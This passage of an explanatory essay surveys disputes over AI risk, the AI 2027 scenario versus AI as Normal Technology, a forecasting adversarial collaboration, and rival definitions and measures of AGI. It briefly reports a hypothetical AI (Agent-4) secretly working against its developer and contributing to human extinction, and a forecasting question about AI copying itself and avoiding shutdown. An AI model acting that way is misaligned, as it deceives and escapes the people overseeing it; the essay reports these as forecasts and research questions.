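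They also make an argument that doesn't depend on the movement's intellectual ancestry. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose. A system that is supposed to do anything has no such purpose, so nobody can test it thoroughly. They conclude that developers should build systems with limited, well-defined uses instead. This argument deserves more attention than it has received, because the acronym has drawn attention away from it.

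James Hughes, who heads the think tank IEET, and Eli Sennesh had already attacked the term "TESCREAL" in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and said that it lumped together people with opposed politics. The objection has some force, since the bundle would include both Kurzweil, who wants to build superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who wants an international halt. Hinton and Bengio came to fear AI after long careers in neural networks, and people can object to the death of the eight billion people alive now without being longtermists.

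An idea can also outlive the purposes of the people who developed it. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson worked out the statistics of correlation while promoting eugenics, and doctors of every political opinion use correlations today. A movement's history is more useful for understanding its values. Nick Bostrom wrote that even the worst wars and epidemics so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Someone who works on harms to a few thousand people may reasonably ask how much those harms would matter to him.

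In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this community works. The paper appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's. It examines online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and describes how these activities reinforce one another. A student might discover AI risk on a forum, get career advice from the people who run it, win a prize for an essay on AI risk and then take a job that the same donors pay for.

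If many people learned their views this way, their agreement is weaker evidence for those views than if they had reached them independently. But the study was qualitative and had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or any other young field with a few large donors.

### What critics of the letters were accused of

Proponents often accuse AI ethicists of ignoring where the technology is going. In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors put "human-competitive intelligence" in quotation marks and called the risks "hypothetical". That wording has dated badly in some respects, since AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad just over two years later. But the reply's warnings about synthetic media and concentrated power don't depend on how intelligent the machines are.

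They also answered the accusation by denying that there was one road ahead on which "our only choice is how fast to run", and by saying that companies choose what to build, mostly for profit. This is a fair point about technology in general, but it doesn't show that the companies will choose differently. Someone could accept it and still think that, unless laws change, several companies will soon build machines that nobody can control.

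Andreessen and others accused critics of wanting to stop AI. This fits some people on the safety side, such as Yudkowsky, but hardly fits Gebru. When the Future of Life Institute, which feared powerful AI, called for a pause in 2023, Gebru and her co-authors responded by asking for disclosure, accountability and "machines that work for us".

### Facts, priorities and trust

The two groups seldom work together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the separation in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), using 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences on machine learning and language processing held between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the two groups.

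The 80 per cent figure may be less dramatic than it sounds. If the fields were equally large and researchers chose partners at random, about half of all collaborations would stay within one field. If one field had four-fifths of the researchers, the share would be 68 per cent. Specialists tend to work with people who use the same methods, so a shortage of joint papers need not mean hostility. Conference papers also leave out much of the quarrel, which took place in newspapers, on social media and at policy meetings.

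Some of the quarrel was about factual questions. One was whether, and how soon, people can lose control of an AI system, which nobody can answer yet. Another was whether headlines about extinction reduce concern about bias, which Hoes and Gilardi partly answered.

Other parts of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 2 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, and they have ten million dollars to spend. Ana would put it all into research on controlling future systems, because the possible loss is so great. Ben would spend it on people whom software has wrongly denied benefits, because he knows how to help them this year and doubts that the research would work. They disagree partly about whether the research would work, and partly about how to weigh a nearly certain good for a few people against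 a small chance of saving everyone.

Trust was a third source of conflict. The pause letter proposed that AI laboratories and independent experts write the safety rules together. Gebru and her co-authors wanted a say for artists whose work companies had taken, gig workers, and people traumatized by filtering AI output, and they did not want the decisions left to academics who depended on Silicon Valley money. Andreessen trusted neither group and preferred to leave most decisions to the market. Even if they had all agreed on the danger, they would still have disagreed about who should make the decisions.

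### The camps by 2026

The Future of Life Institute moved closer to some of its critics fairly quickly. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation concerned with AI, in a letter calling for three American policies to address both current and future harms. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further than a six-month pause, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. The requirement for public buy-in resembles the DAIR authors' demand that decisions not be left to experts and companies alone. The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatures for the statement, about four times as many as for the pause letter.

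In March 2026 the institute published a *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which warns against replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in "unaccountable institutions". Gebru and her co-authors had used similar language about power in 2023. Employees of AI companies also appealed for restraint in a 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

Many AI ethicists have changed their views less. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia both exaggerate what AI can do. Audrey Watters was still making a similar accusation in her 2026 talk to educators. The two camps can now support some of the same rules, such as those on watermarks and liability, but many ethicists still regard the warning about superintelligence as part of the hype those rules should restrain.

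## AI 2027, AI as Normal Technology and attempts at structured disagreement

In April 2025 two groups of researchers published long accounts of where AI was heading. *AI 2027* argued that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* expected AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity had. Both reached far more readers than their authors expected, and a year later Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) still treated whether AI is "normal" as the fundamental question. Unlike Dreyfus and Papert, the two groups met to work out what they disagreed about.

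### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, an invented American company that builds AI systems to speed up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland and others, and the blogger Scott Alexander made it readable. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly (The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025).

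AI 2027 tracks OpenBrain's pace with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Write code well under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly match top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
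| March 2027 | Do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with some advice from people | 10 |
| September 2027 | Surpass every human at AI research | 50 |
| December 2027 | Far surpass the best humans at every mental task | Not given |

AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks in research. By March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coding system, which Kokotajlo and colleagues treat as equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Research still goes only four times as fast, because experiments need chips and writing code is only part of the job. They also assume that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from extra chips, and that AI speeds up only the algorithms. If AI makes algorithmic progress 10 times as fast, overall progress is therefore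 about (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 times as fast.

They also don't expect such speeds to last. If the cost of training a model of a given ability has been halving every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days. But they think progress might run into physical limits after five to ten halvings, when the cost would have fallen by a factor of 32 to 1,024 in about a month. To refute the scenario, a critic would have to show that returns diminish early.

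AI 2027 describes a scenario in which the safety team at a fictional company, OpenBrain, finds signs in the autumn of 2027 that its newest AI system, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. A Chinese rival is two months behind. In one ending, OpenBrain presses on, and its AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and people keep control. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they were aiming for accuracy and that they recommend neither ending as a plan.

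Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The writers have since explained that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, not the year by which they thought AGI more likely than not. Someone might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less, and still not reach 50 per cent until 2031. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen both had medians of 2031. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, that would be evidence against their forecasts, but weaker evidence than the title suggests.

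### Decades of diffusion

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate three processes that people often group together as AI progress. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* happens when people and organisations start using the products, and organisations may then need years to rearrange their work around them. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden advance in invention need not cause an equally sudden change in the other two.

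"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a program that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was of little use. The paper also cites the slow spread of electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them, which took about forty years.

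Earlier stages also depend on later ones, because developers often learn what to fix only after people start using a product. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this with two Google projects. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. After some twenty years of development, Waymo's self-driving cars still weren't taking passengers on motorways when the post appeared, because the company had to test every stage on real roads. Motorway trips began in November 2025. AI research may turn out to be more like chess than driving, and much of the disagreement between the two groups depends on whether it is.

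Narayanan and Kapoor followed the essay with *AGI is not a milestone*, which compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and it immediately affected the war and world politics. They think AGI will have neither property. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, businesses would still have to build products, train staff and earn customers' trust.

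They also think that every kind of definition fails to pick out a moment that matters:

- **Effects on the world.** OpenAI's charter speaks of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Nobody can test that in a laboratory, because it depends on what society lets the system do. An AI system can't replace a medical researcher if the law forbids it to run trials on patients.
- **Inner workings.** Some researchers ask whether a system really understands or plans, which is hard to observe. A system might also transform the economy without thinking as people do.
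- **Test scores.** These are easy to observe, but companies can build systems that pass the tests without being of much practical use.

This is a strong argument against reorganising a business or a government because of a press release, but a weaker argument that nothing sudden can happen. A system that fits no agreed definition of AGI might still speed up research enormously, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about recursive self-improvement.

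Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish *capability*, which is how well a system does the tasks people give it, from *power*, which is how much it can change in the world. They argue that people decide how much power to grant, so more capability need not mean less human control. *AI 2027* describes why people might grant a more capable system more power. In its scenario, OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity because Agent-4 is the best hacker available and the company fears Chinese spies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers, insurers and regulators to punish firms that deploy AI carelessly, but Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a race to overwhelm such caution.

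*AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer that AI is normal from the claim that its impacts arrive gradually. A gradual start does prove little, since the AI 2027 scenario also begins gradually. But Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons why the later stages should be slow too, and a critic has to answer each reason. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, tried to do so in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputed six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits exist.

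### The step where they part

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop where people from both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted an essay that both groups revised until they could sign it. Asterisk Magazine published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

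| Subject | What both groups accept | What still divides them |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much a high score reveals about doing a job |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029 | Whether developers fix this within about ten years or much later |
| Jobs | Most people will still be working in early 2029 | Whether people will still be better at many jobs in 50 years |
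| Alignment, or making AI behave as people intend | Unsolved, so nobody should let AI control critical systems | Whether other safeguards would hold against superhuman AI |
| Automated AI research | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether automation would produce an explosion at all |

They also agree on several policies, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

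The essay shows fairly precisely where the two accounts diverge. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups think AI will remain a normal technology until roughly when strong AGI arrives. Both think that if companies built and deployed it within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. They also agree that automating part of AI research would speed up the research only modestly, because the remaining parts would limit its pace.

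AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology disagree about how AI could get from taking over coding, which the scenario dates to March 2027, to taking over research, which it dates to September. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a company can make that advance inside its own data centres, and that the resulting systems will then learn everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can become that capable only through long experience of real use, which means adoption has to come first.

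Some of the disagreement had been about words. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online law journal, admired the label "normal technology" and expected it to cause "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor also use "AGI" in an unusual way, to mean a property of a system and its surroundings together, so a system that had never left the laboratory could not count as AGI however clever it was.

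Chalmers's subscripts can separate two meanings of AGI. Let AGI₁ be a system that *could* learn any office job as well as the best people, given access and time, and AGI₂ a system that is already doing those jobs. Everyone agrees that AGI₂ can't arrive until employers adopt it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that any laboratory will produce AGI₁ soon, while in November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave even odds of strong AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. So the two sides still disagree about the facts after the terms are clarified. Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, similarly recommends that people who expect a sudden change name the event that will cause it, such as fully automated AI research.

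Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn that it's hard to find middle ground between the two views, or to understand one while committed to the other. The views disagree about whether AI research needs the outside world, and you can't usefully average their positions on that as you could average two dates.

### An experiment in changing minds

An earlier study had people with such different views argue carefully for weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 and published it in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants in two camps. The "concerned" were all experts in AI or existential risk, and the "sceptics" were mainly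 superforecasters.

Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them with a moderator and proposed questions whose answers might settle the disagreement. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant about 31.

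| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

Each group moved towards the other by a fifth of its own starting estimate, but the concerned participants still thought catastrophe more than 160 times as likely as the sceptics did.

The organisers then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even answering this question was likely to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

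An invented example shows why answering a good question may do little to settle a disagreement. Suppose Ana's estimate is 20 per cent, and she would raise it to 24 if evaluators found such a system and lower it to 16 if they didn't. Ben's estimate is 0.12 per cent, and he would raise it to 1 if they found one. Finding one would widen the gap between them from about 20 points to 23, because Ana's estimate would rise by more than Ben's. If evaluators didn't find one, a gap of about 16 points would remain.

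The wording of the question was also unclear. A reader of the summary on LessWrong asked whether it required only a system that restarts its own copies when one fails, which is fairly easy, or one that breaks into secure computing centres, which is much harder. Two people who agreed about what existing systems can do could therefore still answer differently.

The camps had fairly similar expectations for the years up to 2030, much as the workshop would find in 2025. They differed more about the long run, including how soon AI would surpass people and how well societies would respond. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, such as a major fall in population, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this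 result. Much of the gap therefore seems to concern the timing and severity of the harm, but the organisers extended the period and widened the list of harms at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

The journalist Dylan Matthews inferred that disagreement about AI risk doesn't come from a lack of information or from not having heard the other side. He is probably right about these 22 people, but the organisers chose them because they disagreed, and someone with no settled opinion might change their mind much more. The sceptics tended to start from the historical record, in which humanity has survived every new technology, and to want very strong evidence before expecting a break with it. The concerned participants were more inclined to ask why anyone would expect to stay in control of something more intelligent than themselves. Weeks of discussion can correct factual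 mistakes but can't easily establish which starting point is better. The superforecasters' excellent records don't establish this either, because they come from questions that mostly resolved within a year or two.

### The record so far

Kokotajlo and colleagues filled the early part of their scenario with numbers so that people could check it. They graded their own 2025 predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. That figure is an average by category, which the group preferred because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75 per cent.

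At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between April 2025 and January 2027 would become 32, and its year of rapid change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects companies to add chips and staff more slowly in future, so it estimates mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead. A self-assessment deserves some suspicion, as Kurzweil's did, but this one went against the group's own forecast, and the group published the individual results.

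Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up. Companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, few people used them, and coding agents caught on quickly. These successes hardly help in choosing between the two views, since Narayanan and Kapoor also expected a gap between demonstrations and useful products. One miss slightly favours Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that knowledge of how to build AI spreads too fast for anyone to keep a long lead. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group judged that the real leader was at most two months ahead of the next American company.

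A more important miss was how much AI would speed up AI research. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, this speed-up was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. It drives everything in the scenario after 2026, so it matters more than the overall 65 per cent. Replying to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the scenario's authors explained that they had set their starting point too high. They had not yet seen a METR experiment in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent *longer* with the AI tools of early 2025. On this account the speed-up did grow during 2025, but from a lower base. That partly excuses the forecast, but it also means AI research started further from an intelligence explosion than they had thought.

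Revenue growth gives Kokotajlo and colleagues more support. In its grading, the AI Futures Project quoted a September 2025 statement that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. A commenter on Second Thoughts argued that the revenue trend deserves far more weight than anecdotes about firms struggling to use AI. The trend is the best evidence that AI can spread faster than electricity did, but much of the money could come from a few industries, especially software, while most workplaces change little.

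Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Such wide but light use supports their view of diffusion, though the survey is older than both texts. It is little evidence for or against the main claim of AI 2027, because OpenBrain's intelligence explosion happens inside one company and does not depend on other firms adopting AI.

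According to a commenter under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. A reliable assistant would be evidence against his view, but an unreliable one would be little evidence against Kokotajlo's, since Kokotajlo has agreed that AI might still bungle a trip to Paris in 2029. The research multiplier, which Kokotajlo's scenario puts at 3 in January 2027, is a better test of his view. If it stays near 1 while AI writes nearly all the code, the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are probably real.

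## Attempts to define and measure AGI

People on both sides can track the research multiplier without agreeing on what AGI is. Other researchers have tried to define AGI precisely enough to check whether it has arrived. They have to decide what to measure and how much of it is enough, but several have decided only what to measure. A lot of money depended on the term in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, even though it had no agreed definition.

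### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel, worked on a definition with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and found a common idea in them, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this idea into a formula:

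Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set called E.

- **π** is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
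- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about a millionth.
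- **Υ** is the agent's final score, its "universal intelligence".

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests depend on the same principle. Someone asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to answer 10. But the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when *k* is 5, which would be marked wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection matters because all the weights in the formula come from the razor.

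The formula handles narrow AI well. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, because it could learn a little in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and there is no general method for finding K(μ). To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for ever, and no procedure can always tell a program that will never stop from one that is slow. Researchers can only estimate the score, for example by testing an agent on randomly generated programs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a prototype of such a test.

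A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a language has a built-in command for chess, the program for chess is very short and gets a large weight. Legg and Hutter's equivalent of a language is the *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. But because K is in the exponent of the weight, a translator of only 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

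Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent P scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent Q scores the reverse.

| Reference machine | Length of maze | Length of card game | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 5 bits | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Second | 5 bits | 2 bits | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The agents haven't changed, but a difference of three bits has reversed their ranking.

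Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected little change among highly capable agents as long as the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of machine can drastically change an agent's score. Their example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the formula use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter gave the formula a different machine, which put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. AIXI's score dropped almost to zero. With another machine chosen for the purpose, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

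Hutter thus helped show that his own measure was "entirely subjective". A ranking that uses a plain machine may still be informative, since the rigged machines are obviously unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Legg and Hutter also didn't know how a person would score, and wondered whether some learning programs might score about as well. Their formula defines intelligence but not AGI, because it doesn't specify what score counts as human-level.

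### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who had argued against an intelligence explosion in 2017, published a rival definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thought it was a mistake to look for one scale that fits every possible mind. People who are good at running also tend to be good at swimming and climbing, so it makes sense to speak of general physical fitness, but even the fittest person would die on Venus. He thought human intelligence was general in the same limited way: people are quite good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but terrible at finding the longest one. He therefore argued that AGI has to mean ability across the tasks that matter to people.

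Chollet also separated intelligence from skill, defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. Developers can make a system skilled at any task they know about in advance by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed 500 practice games and the other needed 50 million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

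He also had to allow for tasks that hardly require anything new. Let *T* be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples and *S* the shortest program that does well enough in the final test. The *generalisation difficulty* of the task is

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

where H(S) is the length of *S* and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that turns *T* into *S*. If *S* is 1,000 bits long and 50 bits are enough to get there from *T*, the difficulty is 0.05, and memorising the examples was nearly enough. If it takes 800 bits, the difficulty is 0.8. Roughly, a system's score on a task is this difficulty divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and its experience, and its intelligence is an average over the tasks that people value. These lengths are as impossible to compute as Legg and Hutter's K.

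Chollet therefore built a test, the ARC puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. To be fair to both people and machines, the puzzles use no words and are meant to rely only on knowledge that humans seem to be born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

The latest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small interactive environments and measures efficiency by counting actions. A system beats the test if it needs no more actions than people do, on average, in environments it has never seen. Counting actions makes it simple to compare systems with people, but it leaves out the calculation a system does between actions, which could be enormous. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the decision to use a single number "opinionated".

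Critics mostly doubt that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts it as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the only one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC tests may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. Chollet wanted a definition that would push researchers towards flexible systems, and he never claimed it was the only correct one. You can accept his aim without agreeing that a system that solves the puzzles is AGI.

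### DeepMind's levels and profiles

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they compared nine earlier definitions and case studies and decided to judge systems by what they can do, regardless of how they work internally. They rated each system's performance on the scale below and its generality as narrow or general.

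| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, classed AlphaGo as "virtuoso narrow AI" and the chatbots of the time as "emerging AGI". The paper compares systems with *skilled* adults, which is a much harder test than comparing them with adults in general. Most adults know no Finnish, so beating the median adult at translating it would be no achievement, while beating the median Finnish translator is hard.

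Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that generality comes in degrees too, and proposed five levels of it. Their objection seems right, because a system that matches experts at 60 per cent of mental tasks is very different from one that matches them at 95 per cent, and a choice between "narrow" and "general" hides the difference. The 2023 paper also left open which tasks to test.

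Three years later, a DeepMind group that included Legg and Morris tried to fill that gap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, testers would give many unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to both the system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms at each faculty.

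Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This understates the result, because the share of people who are above the median on all ten must be well below half. It would be one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, and the true share is higher because they are related. However, the sample is of ordinary adults, so a system could meet this standard and still do accounts worse than a typical accountant. The same system can therefore get different ratings under the company's two frameworks.

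They did not score any real system, partly because there are still few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They also want to test a system together with its built-in tools. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its *harness*, the software around it that governs its memory, tools and turns. A model could therefore be rated more intelligent just because it was given a better tool.

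### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it gives existing models numerical scores. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus, who disagree about much else.

"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems on ten cognitive domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by looking for patterns in a century of mental test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

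| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

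The total score rose 30 points in about two and a half years, but the scores for individual abilities are more interesting. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. It could discuss a topic such as the Congress of Vienna but would not remember the conversation the next day.

Suppose system A scores 10 out of 10 in nine domains and zero for storing memories, while system B scores 8.5 in all ten. Adding the scores gives A 90 and B 85, so A looks closer to AGI. If each system is instead rated by its weakest domain, A scores zero and B scores 8.5. In an accounts office, A would do excellent work each day but remember nothing it had learned the day before, so most employers would prefer B.

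Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example. They say that a system with 90 per cent overall and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine, which is held back by its weakest parts, but this conflicts with their own method of adding up points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects directly that a system with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory would collect nine points towards AGI. Under the definition, the problem doesn't affect a score of 100, which requires full marks in every domain, but it matters for anyone who reads a score of 57 as "57 per cent of the way there".

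The two lists of ten are similar but can lead to different assessments of the same machine. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long prompts and searchable notes as "capability contortions", tricks that hide a missing memory and fail when a job lasts for weeks. Under DeepMind's approach, a notebook built into the system would count as part of its memory. Ana expected her chatbot to learn the job by keeping notes, so she would presumably side with DeepMind. GPT-5 also lost seven points for speed, which DeepMind's group would measure separately from the ten faculties.

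A perfect score is harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it means mastery of everything they test, and few graduates would manage that. The tests are in English, leave out physical skills and depend partly on the marker's judgement. Another team could reasonably have given GPT-5 a somewhat different score.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its economic results, as outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". This appeals to the many people who care about AGI because of its effect on jobs. But the charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". A country might have 40 office workers who earn $80,000 each and 60 builders, nurses and cooks who earn $40,000 each. A machine that outperformed only the office workers could do 57 per cent of the work measured by wages but 40 per cent measured by number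 of workers, so it would count as AGI only by the first measure.

The economic value of a task also changes when machines can do it. Before computers, firms paid rooms full of clerks to do sums. Sums now cost almost nothing, so a machine that does them perfectly does very little economically valuable work at today's prices. If AI makes legal letters equally cheap, AI's share of valuable work could fall just as it takes over the job. Anyone applying the definition would have to choose a year and use its prices.

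Take system A again, with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory. The definitions would treat it like this:

| Definition | Verdict on system A |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | A score that nobody can calculate exactly, with no line for AGI |
| Chollet | Depends on how little practice it needs to pick up a new task within one session |
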